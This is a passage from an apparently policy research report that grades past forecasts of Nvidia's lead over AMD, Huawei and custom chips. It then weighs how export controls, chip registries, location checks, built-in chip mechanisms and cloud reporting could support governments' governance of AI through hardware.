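Of the 22 graded forecasts, eight came true, two came true in part and 12 failed. Four of the 22 predicted little catching up (one from IC Insights, one from Kessler and two from McGuire), and two of those failed, so predicting that the leader would stay ahead did not guarantee being right. At least eight other forecasts were too vague to grade, including Patel's on CUDA and Schell's advice that Nvidia need not worry much, so the table leaves out the broadest claims about Nvidia's lead.

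The clearest of the forecasts still open can be checked on these dates.

| Forecast | Can be checked |
|---|---|
| TrendForce: custom chips pass GPUs in 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Analysts: AMD's GPU revenue at $15 billion in 2026 | February 2027 |
| McGuire: Huawei at no more than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Bernstein: Nvidia at 8% of China's AI chip market in 2026 | Spring 2027 |
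| DIGITIMES: Nvidia at 35% of high-end cloud chips in 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Epoch AI: Huawei at 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028, with Chinese HBM only | Early 2029 |
| AMD: a double-digit share of data-centre AI chips | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
| AMD: $100 billion of data-centre revenue a year | Early 2031 |
| AI Futures Project: commercial EUV chips from Chinese machines | Late 2030s |

Bernstein's forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to 8% looks less likely to come true than it did when the only evidence was the handful of H200s that Beijing had let in. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of 2026, or 34% of the market, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Even if Nvidia shipped no more in 2026, the market would have to reach about 8.5 million cards, more than twice its 2025 size, for Nvidia's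 share to fall to 8%. IDC's figures also confirmed Bernstein's forecast for 2025, so it would be odd to reject them now. Nvidia's share of revenue or computing power could be lower if most of these were weak, cheap cards.

The same count puts the five largest Chinese suppliers at 47%, and all Chinese suppliers at no more than 66%. TrendForce's earlier forecast of 50% for 2026 may therefore be closer than the nearly 90% that replaced it, although TrendForce counts only high-end chips. The count also casts doubt on Eric Xu's statement in September that Ascends had outsold Nvidia's chips in China, since Huawei shipped 572,000 in those six months. ServerNews notes that Huawei relied on its own data and conceded that such figures are hard to collect.

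### Results by claim, forecaster and horizon

| Group | Forecasts | Came true | In part | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | | | | |
| A rival's sales | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A rival's product or technical goal | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| The leader's share | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output or capability of a state cut off from supply | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Forecaster** | | | | |
| Chip companies | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
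| Research firms | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Governments and officials | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Think tank | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Press and unnamed sources | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Horizon** | | | | |
| Under a year | 15 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| One to three years | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| More than three years | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Only one graded forecast was about Nvidia's market share, and it covered only China. Nearly all the other market-share forecasts are too vague to grade or not yet due, so this kind of claim, which people quote most often, has been tested the least.

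Research firms did best, but Bernstein and SemiAnalysis had the advantage of forecasting years that were already under way. Bernstein made its forecast about halfway through the year, and SemiAnalysis made its forecast two-thirds of the way through. IC Insights made the only successful long-range forecast, five years ahead.

A short horizon helped less than expected, because many forecasters were wrong about the present. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2025, according to the IDC figures in TechNode. At an even pace, it would have passed Kessler's ceiling for the whole year by the start of May, six weeks before he gave Congress that estimate. Some of those chips may have come from 2024 stock, and Kessler was estimating production capacity rather than shipments, but the gap is large. McGuire's median estimate, made with only weeks of the year left,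 was half the true number.

IDC's count for all of 2025 makes these grades more secure. It found that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both worked from an estimate of China's memory stockpile. IDC counted shipments instead, so its figure is better confirmation of their estimates than they are of each other's.

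### Which way the errors lean

The record only partly supports the idea that forecasters always expect rivals to displace Nvidia sooner than they do and underestimate Chinese output, so a reader cannot simply correct for these errors.

Since late 2023, sales forecasts have more often been too low than too high, because the whole market grew faster than almost anyone expected. AMD's first forecast for 2024 was only 40% of the result. DIGITIMES previously expected shipments of custom chips to grow 21% a year and now expects them to grow 111% in 2027. However, Intel, Graphcore and Groq greatly overestimated how well they would do, and TrendForce expected custom chips to overtake GPUs too soon.

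Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output were too low by a factor of two to four in three cases and too high by a quarter in one. These errors fit the forecasters' interests better than a general tendency to guess high or low. Kessler and McGuire, who defended the controls, gave low figures, and Nvidia, which wanted to sell to China, gave a high one. The White House also overestimated Huawei's 2026 output when it was about to let Nvidia sell the H200.

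Slow-moving totals were easier to forecast. IC Insights forecast China's share of its own chip supply to within a percentage point, and McGuire's forecast that Huawei's computing power would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 is close to the current estimate of 3.8%. Both forecasts were ratios, so errors in the numerator and denominator partly cancelled. A government target for China's share missed by 50 percentage points, so slow-moving totals are easier to get right only for someone who is trying to predict them.

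### Why rivals sell more without catching up

A rival usually aims at a chip that the leader has already replaced. If the rival stays a fixed number of years behind, the gap in speed is:

gap = (leader's improvement per year)^(years behind)

A rival three years behind has chips about one-fifth as fast as the leader's if the leader improves 1.7-fold a year, and about one-sixteenth as fast if the leader improves 2.5-fold a year. The gap in speed can therefore grow even if the rival stays three years behind.

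The gap between Chinese and Western chips narrowed for a time. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts it at about tenfold in 2018 and threefold between Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's B200. If that trend continued, Chinese chips would reach parity in the early 2030s. But TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, and Huawei's later chips depend mainly on Chinese factories. McGuire compared the two companies' published plans and found that the gap between their best chips would grow from fivefold in 2025 to seventeenfold in the second half of 2027. Huawei has since brought its next chip forward, which would make the gap roughly thirteenfold.

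A rival's lead in specifications may also change little. The BR100, a Chinese data-centre GPU, was reportedly the fastest on the market when it appeared, but Nvidia's customers stayed with it.

AMD faces the same problem, though its gap with Nvidia is much smaller. It shipped its first Helios racks in the third quarter of 2026, and Nvidia had shipped its next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, by the time Nvidia reported results for nearly the same period. AMD nearly doubled its data-centre sales that quarter but still lost share to Nvidia.

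Nvidia has also reserved much of the supply its rivals need to grow. Its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. If all $390 billion went into products sold at the current margin, it would support about $1.5 trillion of sales, or roughly three years at the present rate. Some of the money probably pays for other things, so the true figure is lower.

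Governments can shift market share without any change in the chips. Nvidia's share of China's accelerator market fell from 55% in 2025 to 34% in the first half of 2026, while the gap between its best chips and Huawei's was growing. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer cards there than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped about 270,000 more. The Chinese market totalled about 2 million cards, the same as in an average half of 2025, during a boom in which the rest of the world bought far more. Khaleej Times reports that many local governments building computing centres in 2025 were under implicit instructions to buy Chinese chips.

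### Could the record mislead?

The 22 rows cover only 15 separate outcomes, and six of the rows are about the same number, Huawei's output in 2025. Most of the forecasts also came due during a single boom. A record like this could look reassuring until the leader loses its position, so it helps to see how quickly other dominant suppliers have lost theirs.

| Leader and measure | Earlier share | Later share | Speed |
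|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, x86 server processors (units) | Over 99%, end of 2017 | 64.5%, third quarter of 2026 | About 4 points a year |
| x86 servers (share of server revenue) | 73%, last quarter of 2024 | 56%, last quarter of 2025 | 17 points in a year |
| Nokia, smartphones (units) | About 33%, 2010 | About 3%, early 2013 | About 12 points a year |
| Nvidia, accelerators in China (units) | 55%, 2025 | 34%, first half of 2026 | 21 points in under a year |

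Intel lost server market share slowly at first and then faster. AMD re-entered the market in 2017 and had about 7% of x86 server processors by the end of 2020 and about 18% two years later. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 35.5% (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*). Its share of revenue was higher, at about 40% by November 2025 (AMD, 2025). Intel lost ground mainly because its own factories fell years behind schedule while AMD moved to TSMC. Nvidia's main American rivals cannot gain the same advantage, because Nvidia uses TSMC too. Nvidia could still be late with a design, and judging by Intel's case, a delayed generation of chips would be a warning sign.

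Intel also lost market share without losing sales. Its share of all x86 processors dropped below 70% for the first time since 1995, yet its data-centre revenue rose 59% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026).

The sudden loss happened mostly because buyers started buying a different kind of machine, and AMD's long campaign against Intel had little to do with it. Tarre (2026), in *IDC says global server revenue hits USD $444.1 billion*, reports that revenue from servers without x86 processors rose 146.4% in the last quarter of 2025, while revenue from x86 servers rose 16.9%. Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45 percent of data center market revenue* attributes the shift to GPU clusters. The price of a server in these clusters includes its GPUs, so the revenue figures overstate how many processor sales Intel and AMD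 lost.

Nokia is the most worrying precedent for Nvidia. Its smartphone sales grew by nearly half in 2010 even as its share slipped, and two years later it had lost almost all of its market. Nvidia's position today looks much like Nokia's in 2010. But phone buyers could switch one at a time, and most had little software to move. A company that trains models on thousands of GPUs has far more to move, although AI agents that rewrite kernels are reducing that work.

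Researchers would probably switch from Nvidia before large buyers do, but so far few have. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts the accelerators named in published papers. Mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213. Both trail Apple's chips, with 998, and Nvidia remains far ahead. AMD reported faster growth by its own measure, saying in November 2025 that downloads of its ROCm software had grown about tenfold in a year.

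### A rule for reading a new forecast

The errors run both ways, so no single correction improves every forecast. A few checks would have caught most of the failures in the table:

1. Restate the forecast with a date, a measure and a threshold. Set it aside if that is impossible.
2. If it is about a rival's sales, add the leader's expected growth and work out the share.
3. Compare the speed with past cases. About four points a year is what AMD managed against an Intel that had stumbled. More than ten usually takes a new kind of product or a government.
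4. Find out whether the rival has secured foundry and memory capacity.
5. If it is about a country's output, find out how much its factories have already shipped this year.
6. Ask what the forecaster gains, and whether the same forecaster has met dated targets before.

Many current forecasts don't say how much market share Nvidia will lose. EconoTimes' *Nvidia faces smaller AI chip share as alternatives grow, Akarca says* reports that the founder of the start-up Callosum said in November 2026 that Nvidia's share would shrink over time. A loss of one percentage point by 2040 would make that true. 格隆汇's *机构：定制AI芯片或将占据更多AI加速器市场份额* (2026) reports Bernstein's view that custom chips may gain share, also without a threshold. It puts the whole accelerator market in 2027 at $50 billion, which is almost certainly a misprint, because Nvidia's data-centre business earns twice that in a quarter.

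AMD's forecast of a double-digit share by late 2028 to late 2030 gets further. CRN Asia's *AMD sees 'very clear path' to double-digit share* reports that the forecast rests on AI revenue growing by an average of 80% a year. Lisa Su expected faster growth in the early years, according to Constellation Research, and analysts' forecast of $15 billion for 2026, up 114%, is consistent with that.

At 80% a year from there, AMD would sell about $49 billion of accelerators in 2028. That would be a tenth of its and Nvidia's combined sales only if Nvidia stopped growing now, so the three-year version will very probably fail. By 2030 the figure would be:

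$15 billion × 1.8⁴ ≈ $157 billion

On AMD's estimate of the market, a tenth would be about $140 billion, and the five-year version slightly exceeds that. If growth averaged 60%, AMD would reach $98 billion, or 7% of the market.

AMD should be able to grow fast enough, since it would need to gain less than two points a year. Getting enough capacity will be harder, because AMD would need roughly ten times as much as it uses now, in a market where Nvidia has already committed $390 billion. AMD sells the chips in question, but unlike Intel it has met its dated forecasts to investors, though none of them looked more than 14 months ahead. The chance that AMD reaches a tenth by the end of 2030 is probably somewhat below even. Its GPU revenue for 2027 will be the best early test, and anything much under $27 billion would mean growth had already fallen below the pace it needs.

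## What the record means for AI governance that relies on chips

If AMD reached a tenth of the market by 2030, Washington would still have about as much power over AI chips as it has now, because AMD depends on the same foundry and memory makers as Nvidia. The tools that governments use or propose for steering AI through chips depend on different parts of the supply chain, so a rival's progress can weaken one tool and leave the others intact.

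### The case for governing AI through chips

Governments could try to regulate AI through its data, algorithms, trained models or chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons to choose chips. First, chips are detectable, because a large training run fills a building with hardware and draws a lot of electricity. Second, they are excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse them to a buyer, which is impossible with a published algorithm or a copied model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary disk. Third, computing power is quantifiable. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand H100s could perform that many in about 12 days at their rated speed.

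Proponents add that few companies make the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometres, so a government has few factories to watch.

Advocates admit that this last reason is also the weak point. Ansari writes that a system that ignores how this concentration could erode "is building on a foundation it cannot control". Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. Barnett thinks governments should deliberately preserve the narrow supply chain.

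### Five measures and what they depend on

Ansari assesses 20 hardware-level mechanisms. Most of them, and most current policy, fall under five measures.

| Measure | Step it depends on | Who must cooperate | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Leading-edge foundries, HBM and American designers | Taiwan, South Korea and countries where smugglers could resell chips | Days to weeks |
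| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | Lithography and other tools | The Netherlands and Japan | Days to impose, years to take effect |
| Registries and location checks | Chip design and sale | Designers and foreign buyers | About a year |
| Mechanisms built into chips | Chip design | Every large designer, including China's under a treaty | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
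| Reporting by cloud providers | Ownership of data centres | Cloud companies and their governments | Months |

### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts chips above a set level of performance, including those that foreign factories make with American technology. Its rules can take effect on the day of publication. Advance notice gives buyers time to stock up, as Chinese buyers did in the four weeks before the deadline for the HBM controls of December 2024.

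In the six cases, policy changes in Washington weakened these controls more than any rival did. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended that presumption, and the bureau now judges each application separately. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers must have a third party test the chips in the United States, check who the customers and their remote users are, and certify that American buyers have enough supply.

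Enforcement has lagged too. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reminded exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even for chips it installs elsewhere. BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023, so some exporters had probably misread or ignored it.

Congress may soon limit the administration's freedom to relax the controls. In July, lawmakers were moving three export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell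 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### Export controls on chipmaking equipment

These controls affect the factories that could one day replace TSMC. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official and an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, told a Senate subcommittee that the controls were the most important the United States had imposed (*China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). He cites a report that SMIC ordered an EUV machine in April 2018 and never received it because of export controls.

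The controls also cut off advice and parts. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers helped Chinese factories plan, install and repair advanced production lines, and sometimes did research for them. Chinese toolmakers have since lost legal access to American components. But foreign toolmakers are still allowed to advise Chinese factories that make older chips, and Allen suspects that some Chinese companies have used this to get help with advanced ones.

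The United States needs allies to control chipmaking tools because ASML is Dutch and other important toolmakers are Japanese. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended American rules to some tools that foreign companies make with American technology. Allied governments can resent such rules, and they give toolmakers a reason to design American parts out of their machines.

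The cases suggest that equipment controls work slowly but their effects last. SMIC got past the 14-nanometre limit that Washington set, but it still has no EUV machine and remains well behind TSMC.

### Registries and location checks

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record where it goes from the factory until its owner scraps it. One is needed because outside estimates of both Amazon's and Huawei's chips have been badly wrong, even though chips can in principle be counted.

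A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A reply from Beijing would take at least about 30 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little by itself, because the network may be congested, but a chip that never replies quickly is worth inspecting.

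Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough to verify where chips are, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. H100s already have a secure area that could hold the key the system needs. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

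The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would make such checks law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism on every covered chip that leaves the country. The mechanism could use location signals, but periodic audits alone would be enough. Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners can move smuggled chips before an inspection they expect. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at short notice.

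Interested parties dispute whether the checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but his account is plausible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

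### Mechanisms built into chips

A more ambitious proposal is to build the rules into the hardware. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of the chip's essential circuitry. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence with a valid digital signature. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

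Another design puts one guarded processor between the chip and everything it exchanges data with. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to reuse the counters that H100s already have for measuring their own performance. Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, so a determined owner could tamper with them.

How secure a mechanism must be depends on who wants to defeat it. An ordinary company would mostly look for software flaws, which known techniques can largely prevent. A government laboratory could cut open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam, but it could not do this to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore recommends hardware on which tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find. The more serious threat is that a government could plant a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in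 a production run.

Ansari takes the lead time from Aarne and colleagues, who thought leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and about four more years to spread them widely enough. Political acceptance could take longer, because a chip that Washington can switch off gives it power over the buyer's economy, and many governments would refuse to depend on one. Beijing has already kept out most H200s, even though they have no such switch.

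### Reporting by cloud providers

Most AI developers rent their computing power, so the companies that rent it out can see how much each customer uses. They already record the number of chips, the hours and the power use for billing. Classifiers trained on such data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has tested them systematically against customers who try to hide their training.

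Requiring reports on large computing clusters depends on who owns the chips and hardly at all on who designs them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so the US government has authority over most of it. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. The order showed that such reporting is practical, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

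A customer can avoid notice by splitting a training run into smaller ones. Researchers at RAND calculated that someone could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, as 58 runs of 10²². Providers could catch this only by sharing information with each other. Custom chips have so far made this monitoring easier, because Google and Amazon kept theirs in their own buildings. Now that Google sells TPUs to outsiders and Amazon plans to do the same with Trainium, some of these chips will end up with owners who report to nobody.

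### How quickly a new mechanism would spread

Because the stock of computing power grows so fast, new chips soon outnumber old ones. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and owners retire nothing, the covered share after t years is:

covered share = m × (1 − 1/gᵗ)

m is the share of new computing power that carries the mechanism. Epoch AI's long-run estimate for g is 3.3, and its more recent sales figure suggests about 2.5. If only Nvidia's chips carry the mechanism, m is about 60%, allowing for the chips that Epoch AI doesn't count. If the chips of the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) carry it, m is about 87%.

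| Chips that carry the mechanism | After one year, g = 3.3 | After two years, g = 3.3 | After two years, g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new chips | 70% | 91% | 84% |
| The four American designers' | 61% | 79% | 73% |
| Nvidia's only | 42% | 55% | 50% |

Coverage could never exceed 60% if only Nvidia took part. With every designer taking part, the mechanism would spread in less than the four years that Aarne and colleagues allowed.

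For a ban on large training runs, the percentage of chips left uncovered can mislead, because those chips may still be enough for a forbidden run even as their share of the total falls. A mechanism that had started at the end of 2025 would have left out about 20 million H100-equivalents. Two years later these would be only 9% of the stock, but they could still fill 200 clusters of 100,000 H100s, and Barnett puts the needs of a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. If developing the mechanism takes 18 months, the uncovered stock will have grown four- to sixfold by the time the first chips with it ship.

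Old chips wear out, which helps. Governments could also add controls to some existing chips. Location checks can run as software on the H100 and probably on later GPUs. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of guarded processor in under two years and then attach it to chips already in use.

### Does governance need Nvidia to stay dominant?

Export controls on chips and equipment don't need a single dominant designer, since AMD, Google and Amazon rely on the same suppliers as Nvidia. American rules already apply checks at the foundry. They presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip if its designer is not on an approved list, and the foundry or packaging company has to show otherwise. A rule of November 2026 made that harder, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's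 note to clients. This kind of check covers even start-ups that regulators haven't heard of, which matters because about 150 companies are working on AI chips.

Location checks and built-in mechanisms are different, because the chip designer has to put them in. When Nvidia supplied nearly all the chips, its engineers could have done this alone. Now at least four companies would have to do it, each with its own hardware, software and yearly schedule. Anyone who wanted to evade the rules would buy the least secure design, so that design would set the level of security. If each design independently had a 20% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of the four had one would be 59%.

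This problem is manageable while the designers are American, since one act of Congress could bind them all. But no American law can make Huawei build anything into its Ascend chips, and SMIC's factories are outside Washington's control, so covering Chinese chips would take an agreement with Beijing. Those chips still make up a small share of the computing power produced worldwide, so the main risk of leaving them out is that China could train dangerous models unobserved.

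### Do export controls wear out the chokepoint?

Critics argue that a chokepoint weakens each time a government uses it. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips have to buy Chinese ones, and the money pays for better Chinese designs and factories. Nvidia loses revenue it could have spent on research.

The evidence for this begins in April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Chinese leaders treated it as a turning point, and Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" to support the chip industry. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to replace American technology, although no significant controls yet applied to YMTC. Chinese suppliers' share of accelerator cards sold in China was 41% in 2025, and some forecasts for 2026 put it well over half.

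Defenders of the controls point to how little computing power China has. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. In July 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." A Tencent executive made a similar complaint the next year.

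Allen also argues that China builds up its own industries whether or not Washington restricts exports. The United States put no controls on the machines that make solar cells, and China came to dominate both the cells and the machines. Tesla's factory in Shanghai now gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped to develop also sell to its Chinese rivals. Allen compares chips to nuclear submarines, arguing that if Washington sold China as many as it wanted, China would copy them and keep paying its own shipyards.

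Both sides' figures can be right, because a ban raises Chinese suppliers' share of the chips that China buys and also lowers the number it can buy. The 5% figure for China's share of the world's stock is inexact, because it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. By one estimate, more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Smuggling on that scale would add about a tenth to the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Nobody has a good count of the rented chips. China's stock can also grow quickly while its share falls. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold and China's share falls from 6% to 5%, China's stock still grows 2.75-fold.

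Neither side can show what would have happened without the controls, because China has been under them since the AI boom began. Beijing set its chip targets in 2015, before any of the main controls, so some of the later effort would have happened anyway. Washington also chose to restrict the hardest technologies, so slow progress there could be due to the controls or to the difficulty. According to Allen, Bernstein found in September 2024 that China's progress in each part of the chip industry depended on how complex that part was, not on how strictly Washington controlled it. Beijing has itself kept Nvidia out since 2025, which partly explains the most recent rise in domestic chipmakers' market share.

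The strongest evidence that the controls have slowed China on balance is the EUV machine that SMIC never received. If SMIC had installed it and bought more, it could have been making 5-nanometre chips for years. Even if the ban made China develop its own machines a decade sooner, those machines are unlikely to be ready before the 2030s. But with foreign machines China would have been more capable but also more dependent, and Washington could have cut it off later. The controls have left China with fewer and weaker chips and a stronger motive to replace its suppliers, and how far it has succeeded in replacing them won't be clear until the 2030s.

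A government's preference among these outcomes should depend on its aim. Scher and Thiergart point out that if export controls and good security kept the United States well ahead, it could govern frontier AI through its own laws, at least for a while. But if it expects to need an agreement with China, Chinese developers' moves to Huawei's chips are a problem, because those chips will carry no American mechanism. Yoon and colleagues, whose game-theoretic model Ansari summarises, conclude that very strict controls can speed up a rival's innovation and very loose ones let it get around them. That is plausible, but officials cannot learn from a model where current policy stands between the two.

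### Renting chips instead of buying them

Governing AI through chips would have limits even if every chokepoint remained. A Chinese company that cannot import a GPU can rent one in a foreign data centre and use it over the internet, and for years American rules covered only hardware shipments.

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to close this gap with a rule that BIS (2026) said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. Anyone who exports, resells or moves the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies even if the owner starts serving such customers only after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to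 get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which the export rules calculate by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 220 of the newer B300s, which fill three racks. Training a frontier model takes far more, at least 10,000 GPUs. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one site.

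The rule has two foreseeable weaknesses. It depends on what the exporter knows, so a customer that hides its Chinese parent company may escape it. And a company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would seem to need no licence for the 7,000 chips. The company could not easily train a frontier model that way today, but methods for training over ordinary internet connections are improving. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and in one project the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

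Selling chips more widely creates more data centres to check. The same rule therefore requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but exempts purchases by qualifying American companies. It also formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for a worldwide licensing system.

### Dangerous capabilities need less computing power each year

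Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, and Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the gain in efficiency at about 400% a year, or fivefold. If a follower has 1/R of the leader's computing power and the amount needed falls by a factor of a each year, the follower can match what the leader does today after:

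delay = ln R ÷ ln a

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies. With R at 14, the delay is 2.4 years if a is 3, 1.6 years if a is 5, and about eight months if a is 60. The formula assumes that the follower learns the better methods and can use as large a share of its chips for one run as the leader does. It also assumes that the follower's stock of chips doesn't grow, so the real delay may be shorter.

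Export controls can delay a capability but are unlikely to keep a determined rival from getting it eventually. The delay may still be very valuable, for instance if defenders use it to prepare. Rules that rely on a fixed threshold also weaken over time, because a model below the threshold in a few years may be as capable as one far above it now. Lowering the threshold would extend the rules to universities and ordinary companies. Barnett thinks governing AI through chips would fail altogether if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

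Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. A model trained on 100,000 GPUs may run on just a few. Once its developer has released it, controls on new chips cannot undo the release. Developers can also get better answers from an existing model by letting it compute for longer, which a limit on training does not restrict.

### Proposals for using the window

Advocates want governments to set up controls while the chip supply chain still depends on few companies. Barnett proposes that governments allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to countries likely to accept future inspections, find existing chips, require location checks that owners cannot switch off, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power in large data centres. The market is moving away from renting, as Google and Amazon start to sell their own chips.

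Scher and Thiergart list the projects that need an early start because they take years. These include chips that can run models but not train them, and data centres that rival governments trust enough to re-run each other's training records there. Physical inspection can be used until these are ready. Barnett and Scher (2025) go furthest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, where they propose an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier development everywhere if governments agree to. They still list the viability of compute governance as a question that researchers need to answer.

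The cases give a rough idea of how much time there is. Built-in mechanisms take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so a programme that began in 2027 would finish between 2032 and 2035. Forecasts put commercial Chinese EUV chips between 2037 and 2044, but the chips could arrive as early as 2031 or 2032 if China needed half the time that ASML did. Chinese machines might make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale from about 2032. A programme to develop built-in mechanisms would probably finish in time, but with little to spare if it started late or the Chinese effort went well.

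Barnett's broader claim that the window is closing is too vague to score by the rules used for the six cases. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and takes this as a reason to act early. The argument is reasonable for measures that are cheap, as location checks seem to be. It is weaker for built-in switches, which cost more and could also serve an abusive government or help established AI companies shut out competitors.

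Some critics would rely less on chips. Ansari cites Mueller's objection that AI computing is only distributed computing, and that governing it would mean controlling nearly all computers. Ball proposes regulating the companies that build frontier models, through private bodies that governments would authorise and oversee. A developer that met their standards would get protection from lawsuits over what its customers do with its models. This would work regardless of which chips the developer used or how little computing power it needed. But joining would be voluntary, and a developer in another country would have no reason to join.
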